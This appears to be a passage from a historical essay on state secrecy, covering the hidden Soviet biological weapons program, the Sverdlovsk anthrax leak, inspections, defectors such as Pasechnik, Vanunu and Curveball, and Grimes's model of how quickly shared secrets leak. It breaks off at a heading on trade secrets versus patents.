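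Some disclosures are bluffs. At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force flew its small fleet of M-4 bombers in a way that made it look much larger. In 1983 and 1984, the US Army tested an interceptor meant to hit a missile warhead in flight. The test directors secretly planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had worked. The first three interceptors did not come close enough for the explosives to be used. For the fourth test, the directors gave up on the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's heat sensors to find, and officials announced a success. The deception also misled Congress. The Pentagon ended it partly because the Soviets might discover it and then doubt real American advances.

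Soviet leaders feared American missile defense. Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington, recalled that they treated Reagan's 1983 plan for it "as a real threat" and believed in American technical potential. This is better than any Soviet evidence Mahnken offers about stealth, but leaders can fear a program without spending much to counter it.

### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Long doubts that revealing a weapon in a crisis achieves much, and Mahnken thinks it unlikely to override the political reasons for the conflict. Jensen and colleagues are more hopeful. Their 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, uses a mathematical model of a confrontation between an aggressor and a defender to identify three situations in which revealing a secret weapon is rational.

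Revealing a secret weapon can help a state in three situations. In the first, the state is much stronger than its rival realizes. Revealing the weapon can give the rival a reason to back down without a direct threat of force. In the second, the two sides are about equally strong, but one is taking reckless risks, perhaps because its leaders feel they are losing ground. Seeing a new weapon may persuade them that they have misjudged the odds. In the third, a state has done badly in another war and reveals a weapon to make up for the damage to its reputation.

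The report applies the first two to an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. If the United States were confident of its advantage, or thought that China was gambling, it could demonstrate a new weapon instead of sending more aircraft carriers and bombers. This would work only if Chinese intelligence noticed the demonstration and Chinese leaders interpreted it as intended, so the United States would have to understand both and support the demonstration with diplomacy. The report does not address Long's objection that China could end the blockade, develop a countermeasure and try again.

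For the third, the authors predicted that Russia would show off new weapons more than the United States in the coming years, to make up for its poor performance in Ukraine. That is plausible, but President Putin unveiled a set of new nuclear weapons in March 2018, four years before the full-scale invasion, so Russia evidently had other motives too.

The three situations cover states that are stronger than their rivals, equal to them or losing their reputation for strength, so there are few crises in which the model would clearly support keeping a weapon secret. Its examples are also hypothetical. The United States faced a real choice in 1986, when it bombed Libya in response to an attack on a Berlin discotheque. The Air Force nearly used the still-secret F-117, but Defense Secretary Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it. He was probably right, because the United States could hit Libya with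 other aircraft, and using the F-117 would have given the Soviets a chance to study it.

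## How did the Soviet Union hide a banned biological weapons program?

The Soviet Union could not reveal its biological weapons without admitting that it had broken a treaty, whereas the United States could unveil its stealth aircraft whenever it liked. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but allowed countries to own them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and transferring them. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, call the convention a true disarmament treaty because it is meant to eliminate a whole class of weapon.

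President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up its own offensive program. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a new and much larger program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union then became one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments with special responsibility for it.

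The convention had no inspectors, and France at first refused to join for that reason. A country that suspected another of cheating could ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

### A drug industry with a second purpose

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s some senior officers thought that the program was achieving little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also far behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and had suppressed the scientists who disagreed with him.

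Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up with Western genetic engineering and saw that the armed forces could pay for it. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but several former weapons scientists told him that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons. Ovchinnikov's ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program and wanted to save it.

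A top-secret 1971 decree ordered military work on the new biology and the creation of Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 or 1974. Biopreparat was officially a civilian body under the ministries for health and medical industry, but it reported to the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defense. In 1974 another decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave institutes a legitimate reason to hire microbiologists and build laboratories.

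Soviet officials called a cover story of this kind a "legend", and Biopreparat's was unusually strong because much of it was true. The Soviet Union had a large industry that grew microbes for protein and used them to make medicines and dietary supplements, and some of the program's plants made ordinary products too. Biopreparat had to hide the purpose of some of its work, but it didn't have to hide its buildings or explain why so many microbiologists worked in them.

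The Ministry of Defense ran its own biological institutes behind this civilian layer. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected Soviet sites, describes Biopreparat in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* as the periphery of the program. It supplied respectability, expertise and technology to the military institutes, which no Western inspector ever entered.

Few insiders knew much about the whole program. It was classified above even nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal, and in its first years very few officials held the special clearance it required. Biopreparat's managers did not know how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed high-ranking Soviet military planners at length about strategy. Zilinskas found that the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two resulting volumes.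 Some of the planners were probably keeping quiet, but many may never have been told about the program.

Estimates of the program's size depend on what people count. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* counts about 50 centers in total, including some that worked only partly on weapons. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) list a medical academy in Leningrad among the military facilities but say it probably did only defensive work.

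Staff estimates vary even more. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), an obituary of the first major defector, refers to several thousand scientists and technicians, while later estimates for Biopreparat as a whole run from 30,000 to 40,000 people. The higher figures presumably include everyone on the payroll, even those who made only medicine.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Ural mountains, began falling ill with anthrax. The disease mainly affects livestock, and people usually catch it through the skin, or more rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. When reports reached the Western press early in 1980, US agencies blamed an accident at a military laboratory in the city. Soviet journals reported later that year that the victims had eaten or handled meat from sick animals.

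This was a good cover story because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. The authorities put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned such meat at highway checkpoints. They also had fire brigades wash the trees and the outsides of buildings in the district where most of the victims lived, which would have been unusual if meat were the source. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

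In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and presented their case to private and government specialists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking Moscow for an independent investigation, attended with three of his future co-authors. They thought the physicians' case was plausible but needed more evidence. Their assessment was fair given what they had heard, but all the information came from the government under suspicion, and no outsider could check the patients' records.

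Meselson's team visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team worked around the missing records. The Russian government had a list of 68 dead, compiled from KGB files to compensate their families. The team compared this list with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. It gathered details of 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

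The researchers were then able to work out where 66 of the patients, some of them survivors, had been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometers from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

Five men who neither lived nor regularly worked in the strip helped establish the date. They had all attended army reserve classes at a base inside it, and the classes began on Monday, 2 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so during the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle had also died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the compound.

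| | Soviet physicians in 1988 | Meselson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How people caught it | 79 by eating meat, 17 through the skin | Mostly by breathing in spores |
| Deaths | 64 | 66 |
| Start of the animal outbreak | Late March | First documented diagnosis on 5 April |
| Source | Sick livestock | Compound 19, on 2 April |

The physicians had given almost the right number of deaths. Their account differed mainly in how people had caught the disease and in the order of the outbreaks. It placed the animal outbreak before the human one, which was necessary if meat was the cause.

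Meselson called the study "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. It was excellent evidence of where the spores came from, but a map of victims could not confirm US officials' further claim that the plant was mass-producing anthrax. Officers at the compound said they had been developing a vaccine. The study did not establish what they were doing or what had caused the leak.

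Some people in the Soviet Union had doubted the official account before Meselson's team arrived. In August 1990 the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published *Military Secret* (Zenova, 1990), which demanded an investigation, and local physicians told the press they did not believe the meat story. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak.

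### Pasechnik and Alibek

By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence had a good deal of evidence of a Soviet program, but their leaders gave it little attention. That changed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organization. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior deputy at Biopreparat who now calls himself Ken Alibek, followed him to the West in 1992.

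Britain and the United States could compare Pasechnik's account with satellite photographs and earlier intelligence. When they could send inspectors, they chose sites he knew well, so the visits tested his claims as well as the Soviet denials. Kelly concluded from the visits that Pasechnik had described those sites accurately. Alibek had held a higher post than Pasechnik and knew more about Biopreparat as a whole. He had also been on the Soviet side during the first inspections, and he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

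Alibek's claims about Sverdlovsk are less secure. He told PBS Frontline that workers at the compound forgot to replace an exhaust filter and soon noticed the mistake. Meselson's team found nothing to confirm or refute this. Alibek also said that hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had been blowing toward the city, which seems too high. At a factory in the path of the spores, one to two percent of the workers caught the disease. At that rate, even if the spores had reached all 1.2 million inhabitants, between 12,000 and 24,000 people would have fallen ill. Alibek may have assumed that people closer to the leak would have breathed in far more spores, but only part of the city could have been close to it.

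If he was right that the workers soon noticed their mistake, people probably died because of the secrecy. Nobody is known to have fallen ill before 4 April, and laboratories did not identify anthrax until 11 April. A warning on the first day would have given doctors a chance to treat people before they had symptoms.

### Why the West complained in private

President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta a few weeks after Pasechnik's defection, but neither mentioned the program. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* says this was for political reasons. The Soviet bloc was collapsing, and Kelly recalls that the turmoil limited how hard the West was willing to press. Western governments had much other business with Gorbachev and did not want to humiliate him.

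Western leaders mostly raised the program with Soviet leaders in private. According to slides published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011), Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told Gorbachev in June 1990 that she had information about the program. He answered, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." Soviet documents published by Hoffman (2010) show that the leadership was debating how to keep up the deception while it rebuffed the protests. But in February 1991 Bush reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the convention, in a passage quoted by Meselson.

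Private pressure persuaded Gorbachev to let inspectors in, which he might have refused to do after a public accusation. But the two sides spent months negotiating the terms, including the length of visits and the size of the team, and Biopreparat used the time to clean up its sites and prepare cover stories.

### What the inspectors saw

A British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials refused to let them into important parts of the main building, claiming it was under quarantine. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the aerosol test chambers were for agricultural projects. None of these explanations convinced the inspectors, who knew from Pasechnik what to look for.

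Moscow demanded visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. It found derelict bunkers and filling lines from the program Nixon had ended, and claimed that the United States had merely mothballed its weapons.

Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and ordered the program to stop. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research funding by 30 percent. It also promised access to non-military sites at any time. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that visitors would be able to take samples, talk to staff and make recordings, though a Russian general told journalists that Russia had questions too.

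The agreement worked badly from the start. In November 1992 a Russian commission investigated the Leningrad institute and invited British and American observers. According to Kelly, the commission watched while the observers asked the questions, then concluded that nothing improper was going on.

In October 1993 and January 1994, inspectors visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk. The new sites shared locations with other suspect organizations or had links to them, but the Russians counted each organization as a separate site, so inspectors could see a neighboring building only by giving up a visit somewhere else. They still found signs of post-1975 weapons work, such as space for filling weapons and large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack.

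Russian inspectors then visited three American sites and a British one. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the inspectors in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The British company, Evans Medical, had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops and showed the inspectors around without much trouble.

The three governments held two technical meetings in 1994 but could not agree on access to military sites. They had planned six working groups, but a minister told the UK Parliament in 1999 that only one had met. The process ended after the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart in April 1996 and got no answer.

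In VERTIC's yearbook, Kelly credited the trilateral process with confirming the defectors' evidence and encouraging Yeltsin's admission. Obolensk dismantled some equipment and two other sites changed their work, though he couldn't tell whether the inspections or Russia's economic collapse had caused this. Kelly had played a large part in the process he was judging, but he acknowledged its main failure, which was that the inspectors never learned whether Russia had given up biological weapons.

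### What did Soviet planners want the weapons for?

In 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defense commissar, said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against anyone who used them first. The Kremlin considered this a serious indiscretion, though the threat could at least serve as a deterrent. After 1972 no Soviet leader could make such a threat without admitting that the country was violating the ban. The Soviet Union therefore hardly faced Green and Long's trade-off between political influence and effectiveness in war, because it could not reveal the weapon even if doing so would have helped.

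The archives that would show how the Soviet armed forces meant to use the biological weapons are still closed. Zilinskas and Leitenberg asked former scientists from the program, who could offer only informed guesses. One idea was to attack Americans who had survived a nuclear war, so that the United States would take longer to recover than the Soviet Union. Many of the scientists thought the target was China, whose huge population worried Soviet commanders after the border fighting of 1969. Others suggested attacks on airfields and ports far behind the front. A weapon held for the aftermath of a nuclear war might have given Moscow some advantage then, but it could not help prevent the war because it was secret.

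Pasechnik told The Spectator (1993) that he had doubted the military value of the shells his colleagues were working on, because the battle might be over before the disease took effect. He said Biopreparat's council had also discussed sabotage that Moscow could deny. Sabotage was the only proposed use that required secrecy, since the victims might mistake the attack for a natural outbreak. But a discussion among scientists and managers is weak evidence of a military plan.

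In July 1989, Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, argued to a Politburo commission that biological weapons were cheap, even though the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Notes quoted by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory show that he called biological weapons the poor man's atom bomb and put the cost of a given result at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear ones and $1 with biological ones.

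The program seems to have had backers before it had a military purpose. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology, and Smirnov wanted to save his department. Kantrowitz's warning that errors survive in secret projects fits this case well, because hardly anyone outside the program knew enough to ask what it was for.

### Did Moscow believe in a secret American program?

The KGB had briefed all the scientists Zilinskas interviewed, telling them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude. Military officers, who depended on official newspapers and the intelligence services for information, had less reason to doubt the claim.

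The American program had closed, but the Soviet belief that it continued in secret had some support. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about weapons that would harm only particular ethnic groups. Such an article would have needed official approval in the Soviet Union, so Soviet readers may well have assumed that this one had it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and complained that he had been shown very little. Without inspections, it was easy to believe that the work had moved to universities and private companies.

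Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth. He offers no document to prove it, though military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. Most likely, many people inside the program sincerely believed in the American threat, and its sponsors encouraged the belief because it was useful. This belief probably did more to keep the program going than to start it, since Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons.

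### What the deception did to the treaty

Between 1995 and 2001, the convention's members tried to agree on a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft, and Dando and Whitby (2025) quote its ambassador, Donald Mahley, as saying that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". The Russian visits, part of a process meant to expose Soviet cheating, had angered Pfizer. That anger had spread through the American drug industry, and Kelly counts it among the causes of the rejection. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) still described verification as the treaty's missing layer.

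Both sides of that argument can use the Soviet case. A treaty without inspectors allowed the largest known biological weapons program to run for almost twenty years. But when inspectors came, they found equipment that could also have made vaccines.

Large fermenters and sealed laboratories are weak evidence of a weapons program, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one suspect site in ten is making weapons, and inspectors would find this equipment at 90 percent of weapons sites and 60 percent of honest ones. Finding it raises the probability that a site is making weapons only from 10 to 14 percent. Now suppose a defector has told the inspectors about a particular test chamber, which they would find at 80 percent of weapons sites and 5 percent of honest ones. Finding the chamber raises the probability from 10 to 64 percent. Inspections of the Soviet sites were useful mainly because Pasechnik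 had told the inspectors where to look, and a system without such information would have been much weaker than its supporters hoped.

After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials withdrew the country's earlier confession and went back to saying that the Soviet program had been purely defensive. The military institutes are still closed to outsiders. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* says there is considerable uncertainty about how much of the program Russia dismantled. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* finds no sign that Russia ever got rid of it. The institutes' secrecy doesn't prove that Russia kept the program, but Russia can hardly expect other governments to take its word after the Soviet deception.

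## How do hidden programs come to light?

Satellites could photograph the Soviet biological institutes but couldn't show what the fermenters inside were for. Western governments had to learn that from an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik. Outsiders can also discover a hidden program through physical traces, procurement records, intercepted messages or an announcement by those running it, and each of these leaves different questions unanswered.

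### What each channel can show

Physical traces are hard to fake and don't depend on anyone's honesty. In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust, which showed that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The dust could not show how many more bombs the Soviets had. Traces also tend to come late, because a program leaves none until it builds or tests something.

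Procurement records can expose a program earlier. In early 1995 UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for its hospitals, but they used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the supply would have lasted almost two centuries. The inspectors could not account for about 17 tons. Most purchases have a more plausible innocent explanation, and sales records rarely show what the buyer did with the goods.

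Intercepted messages show what people inside a program tell each other when they think nobody is listening, but eavesdroppers often lack the context the speakers share. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the UN Security Council a recording of one Iraqi officer telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. The order sounded like a cover-up, but American military historians who later studied captured Iraqi records concluded that the regime had been trying to satisfy the inspectors.

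Whoever runs a hidden program can confirm outsiders' suspicions by announcing it. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk said that South Africa had secretly built six atomic bombs and dismantled them. Because the government could choose what to disclose, international inspectors still had to compare its uranium production records with the material it had left.

Insiders can explain what a program is for and what its managers plan to do next. They can also lie, exaggerate or know only their own part of the work. R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British air staff in the Second World War, thought the answer was to check sources against each other. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, he recalled that in February 1941 an aircraft photographed a German radar station at almost the same time as one of his officers first picked up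 its transmissions.

Jones treated scientific experts as fallible, like any other source. In June 1940 a radio expert told the government that a German bombing beam could not bend far enough around the earth to reach aircraft over England, and his opinion nearly stopped the flight that found the beam.

### The Oslo Report

Jones had been in his job less than two months when his most famous source appeared. In early November 1939 the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous letter offering a report on German technical developments. If the British wanted it, the BBC was to open its German news on a certain evening with the words "Hullo, hier ist London". The BBC did so, and a parcel arrived containing seven typed pages and an electronic tube meant for a proximity fuze. The writer was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, who directed a research laboratory at the German electrical company Siemens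 & Halske.

The report described German radar, large rockets, glider bombs and the test site at Peenemünde. Many officials thought it was a plant, because they believed no single person could have known so much. The Military Intelligence Museum says officials in London suspected a hoax by German military intelligence.

Sterrenburg, in *The Oslo Report 1939*, prints the German text and checks it item by item. He thinks the doubters had a better case than Jones later admitted. The first item claimed that Germany was building several thousand Ju 88 bombers a month, probably 5,000, when its air force had fewer than 50 that autumn. The second called Germany's first aircraft carrier *Franken*, although the Germans had publicly launched it in December 1938 with *Graf Zeppelin* in giant letters on the hull.

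The report was excellent on electronics, Mayer's own field. It said that German radar had detected British bombers 120 kilometers from the coast and that a second type, with a 50-centimeter wavelength, was on the way. It also explained how a ground station could measure its distance from a bomber. The station transmits a low tone by radio, the aircraft sends it back, and the station measures how far the returning tone lags. The report said that a tone of 150 cycles a second would return exactly one cycle late from an aircraft 1,000 kilometers away. A British engineer could have confirmed this by calculation, since a radio wave takes 1/150 of a second to travel the 2,000 kilometers there and back.

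A correct calculation shows that the writer was competent, but a competent engineer could have been working for German intelligence. Sterrenburg's better argument is that a deceiver gives away only harmless truths, and no country would tell its enemy that it had working radar. The big electrical firms worked for all three German armed services, so a senior scientist at one of them could have known about projects in each, which would explain the writer's suspiciously wide knowledge.

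British intelligence soon had a second source. A radar specialist climbed the wreck of the German warship *Graf Spee*, which its crew had sunk off Uruguay in December 1939, and reported that it carried a radar aerial. Officials neglected his report too, and in 1941 British experts were still arguing about whether Germany had radar.

Jones decided to trust the Oslo Report. Along with one or two lucky guesses, it gave him several months' warning of a bombing aid called the Y Apparatus, which the British jammed the first time the Germans relied on it. Sterrenburg doubts that believing the whole report at once would have achieved much more. The report did not mention the two bombing systems that Germany used first, and the British could not jam radio-controlled weapons until they knew the frequencies.

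### Vanunu's photographs

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona. Before leaving in 1985, he smuggled in a camera and took nearly 60 photographs, many in an underground plant that extracted plutonium from reactor fuel. American aircraft had photographed the site in 1958, and American inspectors had visited it several times in the 1960s without finding the plant.

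Vanunu took his story to the London *Sunday Times*, which had reason to be careful because it had bought the forged Hitler diaries three years earlier. The paper questioned him at length and showed his material to nuclear specialists, including Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs, and Frank Barnaby, who had worked at the British weapons laboratory. On 5 October 1986 it reported that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 bombs.

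The specialists could check Vanunu's figures against physics as well as the photographs. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. Vanunu's account implied about 40 kilograms a year, but a reactor of about 25 megawatts, the size Israel had declared, would make only about 9 kilograms even if it never stopped. Either the reactor was at least four times as powerful as Israel admitted or Vanunu's figure was too high. Some specialists suspected the second, and many later estimates of the arsenal have been lower than his figure implied. His photographs were strong evidence that the plant existed, but they could not show how much plutonium had passed through it.

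Israel unintentionally supported Vanunu's claim that it had nuclear weapons. Days before his story was published, an Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where other agents seized him and took him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage, which would have made little sense if he had invented the story. The Israeli government has still never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. American intelligence had concluded in the 1970s that it had them, so Vanunu's evidence probably surprised the public more than it surprised governments.

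### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan in August 1995. The month before, after the inspectors pressed Iraq about the growth medium, it had admitted making biological agents but denied ever putting them into weapons.

Iraq did not know how much Kamel would tell, so it hurried to give its own version first. Officials took UN inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm and showed them crates holding more than half a million pages of documents, along with microfilm and photographs. They claimed that Kamel had hidden the papers without the government's knowledge. Iraq also admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and to starting a crash program in 1990 to make an atomic bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection.

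The documents were more useful than Kamel's own testimony, because inspectors could compare them with sites, equipment and earlier Iraqi declarations. The cover story about the farm was hard to believe, and it raised the question of what Iraq had removed from the crates before handing them over.

Kamel also told UN officials in Amman that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN kept the interview confidential, and it became public only in early 2003. Until then, American officials had cited his defection as proof that Iraq could fool inspectors, without mentioning this claim. The claim deserved more attention, because Kamel hoped to replace Saddam with foreign help and it would have suited him better to say that the weapons still existed. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles, mostly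 in 1991. Kamel had gone home in February 1996 after accepting a promise of pardon, and his own clan killed him within days.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had helped build biological weapons laboratories on trucks, and that an accident in one of them had killed 12 people. The Germans passed about a hundred reports of his interviews to the United States but would not let American intelligence officers question him. In his February 2003 speech to the Security Council, Powell presented Curveball's description of the trucks as an eyewitness account.

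The laboratories did not exist. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that American intelligence had relied almost entirely on this one man for its judgment on mobile laboratories and had never properly checked him. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam.

Some of his story could be checked before the war. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building at Djerf al Nadaf, but satellite photographs showed a wall across their path. Analysts supposed the wall was temporary or that Iraq had put it there to deceive satellites. One of the other sources Powell cited was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled a fabricator, but that warning had not reached the people using his reports.

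Curveball's account was as full of technical detail as Mayer's, so detail alone doesn't make testimony credible. Detail helps when somebody can test it and is willing to accept a bad result. Mayer got his physics right and made his mistakes outside his own field, whereas the wall showed that Curveball was wrong about the layout of a site where he claimed to have worked. Documents and photographs help because they are harder to invent than a story and others can examine them without relying on the witness. A second source is useful only if it is independent of the first, as Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs were of each other when they described the American bomb to Moscow.

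Expectations also affected who was believed. The chicken farm had shown that Iraq could hide a biological program for years, which probably made Curveball's story easier to accept.

### How soon does a shared secret leak?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that large imagined conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have collapsed. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a small chance p of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that it has come out after t years is

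L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the N people exposes the secret in a given year. Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years | Leaks per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, mass internet surveillance by the NSA | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
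| Tuskegee, a study that left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

A program of 30,000 people lasting 15 years roughly matches Biopreparat from its founding to Pasechnik's defection. The chance that nobody leaks in a given year is (1 − 0.00000409)^30,000, or 0.885, so the chance that somebody does, φ, is 0.115. Over 15 years, tφ is 1.73, and the chance that the secret comes out, L, is 1 − e^(−1.73), or 82 percent.

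The same steps give a 69 percent chance of exposure for 10,000 people over 29 years. Those figures roughly match Bletchley Park's wartime staff from 1945 until Winterbotham's book appeared in 1974, so by this estimate their silence was lucky but not extraordinary. For 100 people over one year, the chance is 0.04 percent. At the FBI rate it would be 2.4 percent, and both of the larger secrets would almost certainly have come out.

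The formula was wrong when the number of conspirators changed over time. Grimes had multiplied the current yearly chance of exposure by the time elapsed, so the total chance of past exposure appeared to fall as conspirators died. This is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays out. In March 2016, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced tφ with the sum of the yearly chances over the period. Results for a constant number of people, including the three calculated here, did not change.

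The corrected formula still has another flaw. It uses φ, a probability that can't exceed one, as the expected number of leaks in a year, so even a secret shared by everyone on earth would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. In the original paper, a cancer cure hidden by 714,000 drug-company employees takes 3.17 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses the leak rate but counts in weeks, and 887,000 drug-company employees reach the same point in 45 weeks. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit. The flaw hardly matters for smaller groups. Without it, 30,000 people over 15 years would have an 84 percent chance of exposure instead of 82.

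### How far to trust the leak rate

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen criticizes the model's evidence in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He points out that all three source cases are secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the ones that never did. Grimes accepted that this might make his leak rate too high, but thought his other assumptions more than offset it. In particular, he counted everyone employed at the NSA as knowing about PRISM, when the true number was probably much smaller, which would mean a higher leak rate per person.

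That defense works only if the model's rate is estimated from and applied to the same kind of group. A rate based on an agency's whole staff will make a secret look too safe when applied to only the few people who know it. The 0.04 percent for 100 people may therefore be far too low.

Hagen also objects that the Tuskegee study deceived its subjects from its start in 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. Grimes counted only from 1947, when penicillin was available and the researchers withheld it. Hagen is right about this, and counting from 1932 lowers the Tuskegee rate to 2.6 in a million. The chance that a secret kept by 30,000 people is exposed within 15 years then falls from 82 to 68 percent. But Hagen goes too far in saying that the 40 years prove the analysis invalid. Even at Grimes's original rate, a secret shared by 6,700 people would have about one chance in three of lasting that long.

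Grimes acknowledged that people also differ in how likely they are to talk. Bletchley's staff had signed the Official Secrets Act and were mostly proud of their work, whereas someone who thinks a program is wrong has a reason to expose it. If 10,000 loyal people leaked at a tenth of the standard rate, the chance of exposure over 29 years would be 11 percent instead of 69 percent. The formula roughly shows how risk grows with time and the number of people involved, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular secret will last.

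The most serious objection is that a leak may change nothing, whereas Grimes assumed that any leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen recounts that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and that two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. None of them got the surveillance acknowledged. Edward Snowden did in 2013 because he brought documents. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their results in medical journals, and Peter Buxtun, the health official who exposed the study in 1972, had tried repeatedly before anyone took notice.

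## When do firms keep inventions secret, and what does secrecy cost?

Insiders exposed the Tuskegee study and the NSA's surveillance because they objected to them. Employees of a firm that hides how it hardens steel or mixes a dye have no such reason to talk, and the law usually protects the firm's secret. The bigger risk to the firm is that a rival will hire one of those employees or work out the method independently.

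The main alternative to secrecy is a patent. The inventor publishes how the invention works, and in return the government lets them stop others from making, using or selling it for a limited time, now usually 20 years from the application. After that anyone may use it. A trade secret has no time limit, but its owner has no claim against someone who makes the same discovery independently, as American academics did with GCHQ's, or who buys the product and takes it apart to learn how it works.

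### When is a secret worth more than a patent?

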